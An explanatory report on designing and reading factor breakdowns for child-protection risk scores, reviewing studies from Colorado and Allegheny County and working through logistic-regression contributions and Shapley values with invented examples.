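# Factor breakdowns for risk scores: how to design them, how practitioners read them and whether they improve decisions

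## Risk scores in public services and the reasons shown with them

A risk score is a number, calculated from an agency's records, that shows how likely a stated outcome is for one person or family compared with others. Some public agencies give these scores to the staff who decide whom to investigate or help. A factor breakdown is a list, shown beside a score, of the information that raised or lowered that score and by how much. The people who read these lists usually know their field well but have no training in statistics.

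### The screening decision

When someone in the United States reports suspected child abuse or neglect, the local child-protection agency has to decide whether to investigate. Screeners "screen in" the reports, or referrals, that the agency will investigate and "screen out" the rest. *Sibyl* (Zytek, Liu and colleagues, 2021), a study of a tool for explaining risk scores to screeners, cites national figures for 2018, when agencies received 4.3 million referrals, screened in 56% of them, and found abuse or neglect in 16.8% of the cases they investigated. A child whose case is wrongly screened out may go on suffering, while a needless investigation can cause a family lasting distress and damage a parent's work and reputation.

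In the Colorado county where Zytek and colleagues worked, a team spends five to ten minutes on each referral, mostly going over the details of the case, then talks for a minute or two before deciding. Douglas County, a wealthy suburb of Denver, uses the same kind of team, with at least one supervisor and two caseworkers. *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues, 2019) describes how these teams have had a risk score from 1 to 20 since February 2019. The county tried showing the score before the discussion and after it. Some people worried that teams that saw a high score first would simply screen the family in. The county chose to show the score only after the team had made its decision, and then tested the tool in a randomised trial.

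### How records become a score

The score comes from a risk model, a statistical model that uses recorded data to estimate how likely a stated outcome is for one case. Developers build the model from past cases with known outcomes. For Douglas County, they used 221,519 records from the Denver area and nearby Larimer County, one for each child on each referral between January 2015 and September 2016. They fitted the model on about 70% of the records and tested it on the rest.

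Each piece of information the model uses is a factor (engineers call it a feature). The Douglas County developers had 460 factors after they removed those related to race. They chose logistic regression, a method that gives each factor a weight, adds up the weighted factors and converts the total into a probability. Their version, lasso, also sets some weights to zero, which drops those factors from the model. A more elaborate method built from many decision trees predicted removals somewhat better, but the developers preferred the regression because it was easier to run and interpret. Logistic regression was also a conventional choice. In *A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms*, Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2020) looked at 50 publications on algorithms in US child welfare and found that 28 used logistic regression or a close relative.

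The outcome a model predicts matters as much as its method. The Douglas County model estimates the chance that a child, if screened in, will be removed from home within two years. Removal is a decision by agencies and courts rather than a direct measure of abuse, and Vaithianathan and colleagues call it a "proxy" for the wider set of harms that better decisions might prevent. They checked the scores against those harms and found that children who had ever scored 17 or more were 3.9 times as likely as other children to have a later case involving a death or near-death. For Black children the figure was 1.4, but the numbers were too small to establish a real difference between groups.

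Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used a similar model since 2016. The county Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, give the actual target as court-ordered removal. A screener who has read only the county's description could reasonably take a high score as a sign of probable abuse.

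In Douglas County, the developers then converted the probability into a score from 1 to 20. They sorted referrals by estimated probability and divided them into 20 groups of equal size, so the lowest-risk 5% score 1 and the highest-risk 5% score 20. Because the score is a rank, a score of 20 does not mean that a child is twice as likely to be removed as one who scores 10. The developers set the cut-offs using data from the whole Denver area, where families are at higher risk on average, so Douglas County has more low scores than high ones.

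The developers scored Douglas County referrals from before the tool went live. They found that staff had screened out over 40% of the children who would have scored 20, and 27% of those screened-out children were referred again and removed from home within two years. Staff had screened in 46% of the children who would have scored 1, and only 0.3% of those screened-in children were removed in the same period. The scores separate cases, but most of the screened-out children with a 20 were not removed within the two years.

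The model scores every child on a referral, and the referral takes the highest of those scores. Any explanation of the referral's score therefore applies to one child, who may not be the one the caller was worried about. Allegheny County also shows staff a label in place of some scores. Under the rules its Department of Human Services described in April 2024, a score of 18 to 20 with a child under 16 in the household appears as "high-risk protocol", and the software defaults to screening the family in. Supervisors can override the default, and regularly do.

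### What a breakdown adds

A bare score is one shown without reasons specific to the case. A factor breakdown adds them. The invented example below assumes, for simplicity, that factors outside the list make no difference. The average referred child in it has an 8% chance of removal within two years, and the model estimates a 16% chance for the child being scored.

| Factor recorded for this child | Contribution, in percentage points |
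|---|---|
| Is under one year old | +6 |
| Has a parent who was in foster care as a child | +4 |
| Has a family member with an active court case | +3 |
| Has never been in foster care | −2 |
| Has two earlier referrals | −3 |

The estimate starts from a baseline of 8%. Each contribution is how far one factor moves this child's estimate from there, and together the five account for the difference between 8% and 16%. The first three are risk-increasing factors and the last two are risk-decreasing.

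The last line will look wrong to many readers, since two earlier referrals sound like a reason for concern. Zytek and colleagues describe a similar case, in which two past referrals lowered the score because the average referred child had more. The contribution is relative to other referred children and does not mean that being referred twice keeps a child safe. In general, calling a factor "risk-increasing" or "risk-decreasing" does not mean that it causes or prevents harm. A risk-decreasing factor also need not be what social workers call a protective factor, which is a circumstance thought to make harm less likely, such as a trusted adult in the child's life.

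A breakdown is a local explanation, which accounts for one prediction. A global explanation describes how the model works in general, for instance by ranking the factors that matter most across all cases. Vaithianathan and colleagues publish part of a global explanation for the Douglas County model. Of its 460 factors, 218 concern the family's use of public benefits, 155 concern child-welfare history, 51 concern age and gender, and 36 cover active cases and the number and roles of people on the referral. These counts are useful for arguing about whether benefit records belong in the model at all. A team can't use them to find out why a particular family scored 17, because benefit records might account for most of one family's score and almost none of another's. A team could also read a hundred breakdowns without learning how often the model is right.

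### The people who read them

In the sessions Zytek and colleagues observed, before any model was in use, teams of screeners already spent much of their time listing what made harm more or less likely in a case and weighing one list against the other. A factor breakdown looks a lot like these lists, which is probably part of its appeal. The resemblance may also mislead screeners, since a breakdown can share the layout and some of the vocabulary of their lists but mean something different.

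Screeners lack statistical training and time. Douglas County gave its staff a three-hour session before the launch, much of it about policy and practice. In Allegheny County, the screening office makes more than 80 decisions a day. Staff elsewhere can be even less familiar with the technology. For *Reimagining AI in Social Work*, Wassall, Ashurst and colleagues (2024) interviewed 13 British social work professionals in early 2023. Five worked in frontline practice, and four of those five had come across little AI in their daily work. All 13 disliked the idea of algorithms informing decisions about people. The sample was small and came through a professional association, so it is better evidence of the attitudes such staff may bring to a score than of how common those attitudes are.

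These readers are also accountable for the outcome. In both counties, staff make the decision whatever the score, and a supervisor signs it off.

### Where agencies use risk scores

The same problem can arise outside child protection. A benefits officer may have to pick which claims to check for fraud, a homelessness worker to decide who gets the next flat, and a nurse to respond to an alert that a patient is likely to deteriorate. Each could have a few minutes to interpret a score from a model that someone else built.

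Some child protection agencies now use risk models during investigations as well as at the hotline. Safe and Stable Futures, an advocacy group that favours the models, lists a statewide model in Idaho that supports both intake and the supervision of investigations, and a Los Angeles County programme, begun as a pilot in 2021, that gives supervisors risk indicators for open investigations. Most US agencies still use manual checklists, according to *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026), a brief in which the Administration for Children and Families, the federal child-welfare agency, argues for replacing them. The agency has since announced funding for pilots in *ACF Awards $6 Million to 10 Jurisdictions*, and the Indiana Department of Child Services' *DCS to receive grant from ACF* (2026) puts that state's share at roughly $600,000.

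The expansion has critics. Route Fifty's *HHS wants states to use more predictive analytics in child welfare* (2026) notes that the Associated Press reported possible bias and a lack of transparency in the Allegheny tool in 2022, and that the Justice Department was reportedly examining it the following year. The county replied that the tool had reduced racial disparities. Rittenhouse and colleagues, two of whom helped build the tool, support this claim. They estimate that the gap in screen-in rates between referrals involving Black and White children, which was 11 percentage points before the tool, shrank by about 3 points. Their result concerns the score and the default decisions attached to it, so it doesn't show what a list of reasons would add.

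### Four hopes for a breakdown

People who propose factor breakdowns hope that showing the factors will build warranted trust in the score, help staff resolve disagreements with it, expose errors and provide reasons that staff can record.

Trust is warranted when staff rely on the score more where it is accurate and less where it is wrong. Some staff do distrust scores shown without reasons. In interviews described in the Allegheny County department's 2024 summary, screeners did not know what data went into the score or how the model weighted it, and some reran the tool with slightly different data to find out. A breakdown would answer part of their question. But it could also make staff trust all scores more, including wrong ones, and so lead to what researchers call overreliance, which means following a model's output when it is wrong.

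A list of reasons is most obviously useful when staff disagree with the score. Suppose a team wants to screen out a family with a score of 19, and the breakdown shows that most of the score comes from referrals made years ago about an adult who has since moved out. The team can then consider whether those referrals still matter. A breakdown might also help when the score is low but the allegation is grave. Douglas County told its staff in training that the score reflects nothing about the current allegations, so a low score does not contradict an alarming report. Seeing only history in the breakdown might remind staff of this.

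A worker who knows the family could spot an error in the record from the list of factors, such as a four-year-old listed as an infant. Errors in how the model weighs factors are much harder to see from a single case. Zytek and colleagues looked for screeners using explanations to correct the model's logic and found no evidence of it. They suggest that the screeners had too little time, were already analysing every case themselves, and tended to discount the model altogether when they thought it was wrong.

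The argument for recording reasons is that someone may later review the decision. In Douglas County, a second supervisor reviews any team decision to screen out a child under six, and managers planned to review high-scoring referrals that a team wanted to screen out. A factor breakdown gives the team ready-made wording for the file, but the reasons for a score are not the reasons for a decision. A team that copies the list into its notes has recorded how the model reached a score of 19, but perhaps not why the team agreed with it. Zytek and colleagues listed accountability among the problems that local explanations might ease, but set it aside for these screeners because accountability there always rests with people.

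Evidence for one of these claims gives little support to the others. A survey in which staff report more trust cannot show that the trust is warranted. To test that, researchers have to compare what staff do when the score is right with what they do when it is wrong. To learn whether a breakdown helps when the team and the model disagree, they would follow what happened to the children in those cases. To test whether staff find errors, they would plant some and count how many the staff catch. To judge the recorded reasons, someone has to sit in on the discussion and then read the file.

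## What workers do with a score that comes without reasons

For years, some child-protection agencies have given staff risk scores without reasons, and researchers have studied how staff use them. A factor breakdown has to lead to better decisions than the score alone. If the score alone already improves decisions, adding reasons could improve them further, make no difference or make them worse.

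### A trial of a bare score

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) provides the best evidence that a score without reasons can help. It reports a randomised trial that ran in one of Colorado's largest counties from November 2020 to March 2022. The first time someone reported a household during the trial, software randomly assigned it to one of two groups. The team deciding whether to investigate could see a risk score for each child in the first group, but the same screen showed no score for the second. A household stayed in its group if someone reported it again. The analysis covers 4,681 children.

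The model closely resembled the one in Douglas County and predicted the same outcome on the same 20-point scale. It relied mostly on the household's history with child protection and used no information about the current allegation. Workers knew what kinds of data went in and what the model predicted, but nobody told them why a particular score was high or low. Teams usually looked up the score after someone had read the whole allegation aloud and before deliberating. The screen also showed the chance of removal at each score, from under 0.5% at a score of 1 to 48% at a score of 20, but teams seem to have discussed only the score.

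Grimon and Mills compared the two groups using hospital records from across the state. Children in the score group had 21% fewer injury admissions, or roughly 13 per 100 children instead of 17. If the score had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 7 times in 100 (p = 0.068), just above the usual cut-off of 5 in 100. They also combined six kinds of hospital visit that can point to abuse or neglect, including injuries, into a single harm index, which was 0.05 standard deviations lower in the score group (p = 0.046). That is a small change for the average child relative to how widely children differ from one another. For comparison, children whom the county removed during the trial had an index 0.46 standard deviations higher than the rest.

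Researchers can register a plan of analysis before a trial, which makes it harder to pick out the most flattering result afterwards. Grimon and Mills registered the six kinds of visit but not how they would combine them, so their main result depends partly on a choice they made later. They tried four other ways of combining the visits, and all gave effects in the same direction, with p-values between 0.045 and 0.100. They had not registered the trial's most dramatic result either, a 60% fall in the share of children in the worst 1% of the harm index. Two other results were also unregistered, a slightly larger effect among children referred in the first year, whom they could follow for longer, and an apparent narrowing of the gap in harm between girls and boys. The comparisons they had registered, by race, ethnicity and income, also suggested narrower gaps, but none of these changes was statistically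 clear.

The trial had other weaknesses. A coding error overwrote some households' group assignments, so Grimon and Mills had to drop 238 children. They found no clear change in removals or repeat referrals, but the trial was large enough to detect only a very large change in removals. The work is part of a research programme co-led by Rhema Vaithianathan, whose centre built the tool. A real reduction in harm still seems likely, but its size is very uncertain.

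### What changed in the discussions

Teams screened in about 30% of children with or without the tool, and in both groups high-scoring children were about as likely to be investigated as low-scoring ones. More investigations of high-scoring children therefore don't explain the result. This is less surprising given that state law requires an investigation for some allegations whatever the family's history, and rules one out for others. Many high-scoring children also had an open case or a recent investigation, so another visit might have added little.

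Teams with the score seem instead to have made better choices among children with similar scores. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children these teams screened in, compared with 6% for teams without the score. The children they screened out later had slightly fewer of the hospital visits in the harm index. The difference was largest for screened-out children with a score of 20, whose harm index was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average without the tool and 0.1 above with it (p = 0.070).

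To find out why, Grimon and Mills examined the notes that teams typed during their discussions. They listed words that teams might use more often if the score directed their attention to the household and its past. Teams with the score were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody (p = 0.059) and about 4 points more likely to use words such as "prior", "new" and "immediate" (p = 0.039). Nearly all of the reduction in harm came from complicated referrals, such as those where the notes contained a question mark or the word "unclear".

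Grimon and Mills propose that the score summarised a long and disorganised history, which left the team more time to consider the new allegation in light of that history. This fits the results, but the evidence is weak because the differences in wording are small and word counts don't measure the quality of a discussion. They also accept that seeing any number, high or low, might have reminded teams to think about family history.

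If their account is right, the score helped even though no one knew what had produced it. Workers could already look up nearly all of the information the model used, and seeing the score may have prompted them to use that information better. With a breakdown, they might find the right part of the record more quickly, but they might also see a reason not to open the record at all.

### The Douglas County transcripts

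A study of Douglas County, also in Colorado, suggests that a bare score is much less useful. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed word-for-word transcripts of 41 team meetings, which covered 207 referrals and were recorded soon after the county introduced its tool. Only some teams, chosen at random, had access to the score, and they were supposed to open it after discussing the case and reaching a view.

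When the score agreed with the team, someone usually remarked that it made sense and the team moved on. Eiermann and colleagues found no case in which a worker questioned a score that supported the team's decision. Scores in the middle of the range frustrated people because a team has to screen a family either in or out, and nobody knew which decision a 12 supported. One worker called it "a very neutral number". The display showed the chance of removal at each score, which could have helped, but here too the teams talked only about the score.

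When the score conflicted with the team's judgment, workers looked for reasons the score might be wrong and almost never reopened the decision. Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed the outcome. In one, a team had decided to screen out an allegation of physical abuse because important details were missing. After seeing a score of 16, a worker returned to unexplained cuts on the child. In the other, a team had screened out an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open referral. After seeing a score of 20, a worker contacted the colleagues handling that referral and proposed a single investigation. In both cases the score prompted a worker to return to evidence the team already had, much as Grimon and Mills suggest.

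Eiermann and colleagues also tested whether teams were more likely to screen in families with higher scores, and found no association (p = 0.72). They take this as confirmation that the scores rarely changed minds. The transcripts support that conclusion, but the statistical test adds little, because Grimon and Mills found the same lack of association in a county where the score seems to have reduced harm. A team can use a score to think harder about a case without following it.

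The transcripts come from a larger randomised trial of the Douglas County tool by Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman, published as *Algorithms and Decision-Making* (2025). All three also worked on the transcript study. According to Eiermann and colleagues' summary of the trial, teams with the score were slightly more likely to screen in high-risk cases and no less likely to screen out low-risk ones. Grimon and Mills, who cite an earlier version, add that discussions became a little shorter and that the trial had too little statistical power to show whether children were better off.

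### The reasons workers supply

In Douglas County, workers who were given no list of reasons for the score made up their own. Teams made a game of guessing the score. In one exchange, a worker guessed 8 and learned that the score was 15. The worker asked whether the family had much history, heard that it did not, and decided to stick with 8.

Some of the workers' theories about the scores were sound. They expected families with long child-protection histories to score high and knew the model had no access to the current allegation. Other theories were guesses about particular factors. One team attributed a high score to a parent's drinking and thought the model could not account for the parents' recent sobriety. Another worker thought a death in the family should produce a high score and that the tool had a problem if it didn't.

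The clearest mistake was that many workers assumed the model used parents' criminal records. It used child-protection and public-benefits records. Teams looked up parents' court records and child-protection records in the same step and called both "priors". One worker explained a low score by saying that the family's only history was a drink-driving charge, which the model could not have counted. Another thought that a child's score would have been 1 without the criminal history in the file. The county's training had covered where the data came from, but some workers admitted that they had not read the materials or did not know which records the model used.

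A mistake like this can affect a decision, because a worker who wrongly believes that an old conviction raised a score will discount the score for a factor that was never part of it. Workers looked for faults only in scores they disagreed with, so their theories mostly gave them reasons to keep the decision they had already made.

Workers in Allegheny County had similar habits after about five years with their tool. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors. The county had told workers little about the model, for fear that they would adjust what they entered to get the score they wanted. So workers bet on scores and compared notes across the office. Some estimated a relative's contribution themselves by rerunning the tool without that person, then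 with them, and taking the difference between the scores.

Kawakami and colleagues checked some of the workers' theories against the model's published documentation:

| What workers believed | What the model did |
|---|---|
| Repeated referrals raise the score | Correct |
| Younger alleged victims get higher scores | Largely correct |
| More people on a referral means a higher score | Partly correct: more parents, alleged perpetrators or victims raised it, but more children lowered it |
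| More contact with public services means a higher score | Partly correct: a record of substance abuse raised it slightly and some other mental-health records lowered it, while welfare records had played no part since 2018 |
| The current allegation makes little or no difference (some workers) | Wrong: since 2018 the model had used the broad type of allegation |

The workers were fairly good at working out what affected the score, given how little information they had. They were better at naming a factor than at knowing whether it raised or lowered the score, and Kawakami and colleagues could not tell whether the workers had any sense of how much each factor mattered. Some workers came to distrust the tool after seeing results that made no sense to them. One supervisor, for example, saw a score drop from 14 to 7 on a rerun with no apparent change in the data.

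Workers adjusted what they entered even though the model was kept obscure. One correctly believed that the type of allegation affected the score and was wary of entering too many types in case they raised it unfairly. Several workers said they would make better use of the score if they knew what was behind it, and one suggested showing the top three factors. *A Case Study of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Agencies* (Farley, Loper and colleagues, 2023) reports a related complaint from staff in two county agencies. They valued the tool as an extra source of information, but their limited understanding of it made it less useful.

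The Allegheny workers' decisions also depended on how free they felt to disagree with the score. Allegheny County DHS (2024), the department that runs the hotline, writes that screeners "always maintain the discretion" over how to use the score, but some of the workers whom Kawakami and colleagues met felt less free than that. They knew that an analytics team held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode the highest scores, and some said they had gone along with a score against their own judgement. One worker said that the score had never changed their recommendation. Researchers then watched the same worker switch from screening a family out to screening it in after seeing a high score, although the score was not high enough to require it. A list of reasons would do little to relieve this kind of pressure, and might even make it easier for workers to write up decisions they think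 are wrong.

### When the score itself is wrong

Workers' doubts about scores are useful if they doubt the scores that are wrong. A fault in the Allegheny tool gave researchers an unusual chance to check whether they do. For some time after the launch in August 2016, the software wrongly set some of the model's inputs to zero, so staff sometimes saw scores that were too high or too low, though usually not by much. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) worked out what the scores should have been and compared them with the decisions staff had made.

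At that time the software marked the highest-risk referrals as "mandatory" investigations, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to screen one out. They screened in 66% of all referrals with this label, but only 57% of those that had it by mistake. They did even better with scores that were too low. Among referrals that showed a score between 11 and 15, staff screened in almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Staff were still paying attention to the tool, since the screen-in rate for referrals that deserved the mandatory label rose from 58% before the launch to 71% afterwards.

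These figures don't show that anyone noticed the fault. Workers had heard the call and could open the original records, where the missing history was still visible. If they gave those sources their usual weight, their decisions would have moved closer to the right answer without anyone suspecting that the score was wrong. They still screened in more than half of the referrals that carried the label by mistake.

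De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that if the tool had given reasons for its scores, workers might have seen that the inputs were wrong and reported the fault. Or they might have trusted the summary and stopped checking the records, which would have made them more likely to miss children at high risk. Both seem plausible. A worker could easily catch a breakdown that listed "no earlier referrals" for a family with ten of them, but only if they had looked at the file.

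De-Arteaga and colleagues also note that many of these workers learned the job before the score existed. Newer staff may be less able to resist a bad score. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of a child abuse hotline, found that less experienced workers followed the scores more closely than senior colleagues who had worked without scores. The study compares workers with different careers, so it can't show that inexperience was the cause. If it was, the protection that De-Arteaga and colleagues observed could fade as experienced staff leave.

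### Why the two Colorado counties may differ

The trial by Grimon and Mills suggests that a bare score helped children, while the Douglas County transcripts show teams mostly explaining it away. Timing is the most convincing explanation for the difference. In Grimon and Mills's trial, teams saw the score before they deliberated, so it could affect the discussion. In Douglas County, they saw it after they had more or less decided, so it could only confirm or challenge their decision. That order was meant to stop a high score from settling the matter, but it may also have prevented the score from being useful. No trial has compared the two orders, so this explanation remains a guess.

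Training may have mattered too. Grimon and Mills say that workers in their county understood what the tool covered, and that supervisors could still describe it correctly when the trial ended. In Douglas County, misunderstandings about the data were common. But Grimon and Mills relied on conversations with supervisors, while the Douglas County finding comes from recordings of ordinary meetings, where mistakes are much easier to detect. Recordings from Grimon and Mills's county might have shown the same confusion.

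The studies also measured different things. Grimon and Mills tracked children's outcomes in hospital records. Eiermann and colleagues examined what teams said and decided, and a more careful choice among similar families would barely show in that data. Even if the 0.05 reduction in the harm index had also occurred in Douglas County, the 207 transcripts could not have shown it.

The larger Douglas County trial would also have had difficulty detecting a benefit. Fitzpatrick and colleagues randomised teams by day, so teams could review the same family without a score in March and with one in June. Most referrals involve previously reported families, so the two groups became more alike over time. The Covid-19 pandemic also disrupted the trial. The lack of a clear benefit for children in Douglas County is therefore weak evidence that there was none.

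The scores may have been more informative in the county that Grimon and Mills studied than in Douglas County, whose model was built on data from neighbouring counties. A child who scored 20 had a 48% chance of removal in the first county and a 35% chance in Douglas County.

Results from elsewhere are just as mixed. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, ran a randomised trial with 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. When supervisors had a score beside the usual records, the children at highest predicted risk were more likely to enter foster care or receive services, and there were fewer later reports of maltreatment. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a large western county where, because of a technical limit, teams could see scores in the morning but not in the afternoon.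 Seeing the score led teams to investigate modestly fewer low-risk families, though this effect faded with time, and made no difference for higher-risk ones. A score without reasons can therefore change decisions about high-risk cases, low-risk cases or hardly any, depending on where and how an agency introduces it.

### The missing comparison

Both Colorado trials compared teams that saw a bare score with teams that saw no score, so they cannot show whether a factor breakdown would have increased or reduced the benefit. Grimon and Mills suspect that the tool worked partly because it was simple, and they list how to explain and present scores among the questions for future research.

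The workers' mistakes give some idea of where a breakdown could help. For the confusion over criminal records, a short list of the records the model uses, pinned up in the meeting room, would have worked better than a breakdown. A worker who sees no convictions on a breakdown may conclude that they happened not to matter this time, whereas the list would correct the mistake for every case at once. But an Allegheny screener could not have learned from such a list whether a score of 19 came mostly from a father who had not seen the child in years. The screener would need accurate reasons specific to that case.

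## Calculating each factor's contribution

A factor breakdown is easier to calculate for some models than for others. In a logistic regression, each contribution takes one subtraction and one multiplication. If a model's factors affect one another, the designer also needs a rule for dividing credit among them. In either case, the designer's choices can change the size of a contribution or even reverse its sign.

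### Contributions in a logistic regression

A logistic regression adds up its factors' contributions in log-odds. The odds of an outcome are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 20% chance means odds of 0.25. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, here about −1.4. A 50% chance has log-odds of 0, and anything less likely has negative log-odds.

A factor's weight in the model is its coefficient. For models that add up weighted factors, Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, give a simple formula:

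contribution = coefficient × (this case's value − baseline value)

The baseline value is usually the factor's average in a chosen comparison group. The table below applies the formula to an invented child, using other referred children as the comparison group. The last column shows the running total in log-odds and the corresponding probability.

| Factor | This child | Average referred child | Coefficient | Contribution | Running total |
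|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | | | | | −2.5 (7.6%) |
| Under one year old (1 = yes) | 1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | +0.9 | −1.6 (16.8%) |
| Active court cases in the family | 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | +0.7 | −0.9 (28.9%) |
| Has been in foster care (1 = yes) | 0 | 0.25 | 1.6 | −0.4 | −1.3 (21.4%) |
| Months on benefits in the past year | 2 | 6 | 0.05 | −0.2 | −1.5 (18.2%) |

A yes-or-no factor counts as 1 or 0, so an average of 0.1 means that one referred child in ten is under a year old. This child has never been in foster care, which contributes −0.4 because a quarter of referred children have been. The four contributions total +1.0 and raise the log-odds from −2.5 to −1.5. To turn log-odds L into a probability, the designer calculates 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᴸ), where e is about 2.718.

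The baseline of 7.6% is the probability that corresponds to the group's average log-odds, not the group's average risk. Suppose a group has two children, with log-odds of −4 and −1. Their average log-odds is −2.5, which corresponds to 7.6%, but their risks are 1.8% and 26.9%, which average 14.3%. In this example, a screen that described 7.6% as "the average risk for referred children" would understate the average risk by almost half.

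### Log-odds are not percentage points

A +0.9 next to "under one year old" raises the child's probability by an amount that depends on what the probability was before. Adding 0.9 to the log-odds always multiplies the odds by about 2.5, but this raises a probability of 50% by 21 percentage points and a probability of 1% by only 1.4.

The same problem arises within a single case. In the table, being under one comes first and raises the estimate from 7.6% to 16.8%, or 9.2 points. If the designer had added the court cases first, being under one would have raised the estimate from 14.2% to 28.9%, or 14.7 points. If being under one had come last, it would have raised the estimate by 9.9 points. The child, the model and the final estimate are the same each time, so the jumps in the last column depend on the order of the rows as well as the effects of the factors.

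A factor's log-odds contribution, such as +0.9, is the same whatever order the factors are added in, but few caseworkers can make sense of log-odds. Designers who want to show percentage points, which do depend on the order, usually average each factor's contribution over all possible orders.

### Shapley values

Order matters even more when one factor changes the effect of another. Suppose a hospital's model estimates a patient's risk of deteriorating as 0.10 with neither a fast heart rate nor low blood pressure, 0.20 with only a fast heart rate, 0.15 with only low blood pressure, and 0.45 with both.

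For a patient with both signs, the risk is 0.35 above the baseline of 0.10. The two separate effects, 0.10 and 0.05, account for 0.15 of that increase. The remaining 0.20 appears only when the signs occur together, and the model provides no basis for assigning it to either one.

| Order of adding the factors | Added by fast heart rate | Added by low blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate, then blood pressure | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 | 0.45 − 0.20 = 0.25 |
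| Blood pressure, then heart rate | 0.45 − 0.15 = 0.30 | 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05 |
| Average | **0.20** | **0.15** |

The averages are called Shapley values. They add up to 0.35, and each factor gets its separate effect plus half of the shared 0.20. Lloyd Shapley proposed the method in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. Chen and colleagues explain it with the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. Each employee's share is the extra profit they bring, averaged over the groups they might join. According to *shapr* (2025), a paper on software for calculating these values, Štrumbelj and Kononenko were the first to apply the method to a model's predictions, in 2010.

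With more than two factors the general formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

- φᵢ (phi) is the contribution of factor i.
- n is the number of factors.
- S is a set of factors that does not include i, and |S| is the number of factors in it. S can be empty.
- Σ means that the designer works out the expression for every possible S and adds up the results.
- v(S) is the model's output when it has this case's values for the factors in S and stand-in values for the rest.
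- S ∪ {i} is the set S with factor i added, so the second bracket is the difference that i makes to that set.
- The exclamation mark means a factorial: 3! is 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! is 1.

The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the factors in S come before i. With two factors, this share is always one half, so the formula gives the plain average in the hospital example.

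Shapley values have four guaranteed properties, and no other way of sharing credit has all of them:

- The contributions add up exactly to the difference between the case's score and the baseline.
- Two factors that make the same difference to every set get the same contribution.
- A factor that makes no difference to any set gets zero.
- If a score is the sum of two models' outputs, each factor's contribution to it is the sum of its contributions to the two outputs.

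For a logistic regression on the log-odds scale, a factor adds the same amount whatever order the factors are added in, so the average over all orders is also that amount, and the simple formula and the long one agree. On the probability scale, they give different results. For the invented child, filling in absent factors with their average values, the Shapley values are +9.7 percentage points for being under one, +7.6 for the court cases, −4.5 for never having been in foster care and −2.2 for the months on benefits. Before rounding, they add up to the 10.7-point difference between 7.6% and 18.2%. A caseworker can read these numbers more easily than log-odds, but they apply only to this child, because being under one would add a different number of points for another child.

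If the score is a rank, like Douglas County's, contributions in log-odds or percentage points don't add up to it. The designer can instead treat the final score as the output v and calculate Shapley values in score points. Otherwise the breakdown explains the probability behind the score, and the screen should make this clear.

### How the baseline can reverse a sign

A factor's contribution is how much it raises or lowers the score relative to a comparison group, so it depends on which group the designer chooses. Suppose the coefficient for past referrals is +0.3 per referral and a child has had two, while referred children have had four on average and all children in the county have had 0.1. The contribution is 0.3 × (2 − 4) = −0.6 if the designer compares the child with referred children, and 0.3 × (2 − 0.1) = +0.57 if the comparison is with all children in the county.

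Both are correct. Moving to the lower average subtracts 1.17 from the baseline and adds 1.17 to the contribution, so the child's score stays the same. The same arithmetic explains why two past referrals lowered a child's score in the example from Zytek and colleagues.

In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods for calculating contributions, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that this sensitivity to the baseline is a fault only when a researcher doesn't state the baseline or presents the result as the only possible one. They cite work on a related method in which switching from a baseline of zeros to an average baseline could reverse the sign of most factors' contributions. Their argument seems fair for researchers, who can look up the baseline and think about what it means, but a screener with five minutes is more likely to assume that a minus sign means good news.

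The comparison group should match the decision. Screeners choose among referrals, so other referred children are usually the natural group. A prevention programme deciding which families to approach might instead compare each child with all children in the county. Chen and colleagues give the example of comparing an older man with other older men to find out why his risk of death differs from theirs. The drawback of a narrow group is that any factor all its members share contributes nothing to the breakdown. If the designer compares an infant only with other infants, being under one contributes 1.0 × (1 − 1) = 0, even though the model still uses it and it may be the main reason for the score.

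A county that borrows a model has to choose between its own averages and those of the place where the developers built it. The averages also change over time, so if the county updates them every year, a family's breakdown can change even when its record, the model and the score stay the same.

### Filling in the absent factors

The formula for Shapley values uses the model's output when only some of the factors are known. Most models can't run with missing inputs, so the designer has to choose values to fill in. The hospital example used normal readings. There are three common ways to choose these values, and they can give different contributions for the same case.

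The simplest method is to replace each absent factor with a fixed value, such as zero or the average. It is quick, but the results depend heavily on the value chosen. Chen and colleagues describe two equivalent models, one that codes men as 0 and one that codes them as 1. If absent factors are set to zero, being male contributes nothing in the first model and −10 in the second, even though the man and the prediction are the same. Using averages solves that problem but produces descriptions of people who don't exist. In the invented child's case, the average used for age describes a child who is one-tenth an infant. A logistic regression can handle such a value, but other models may give odd results.

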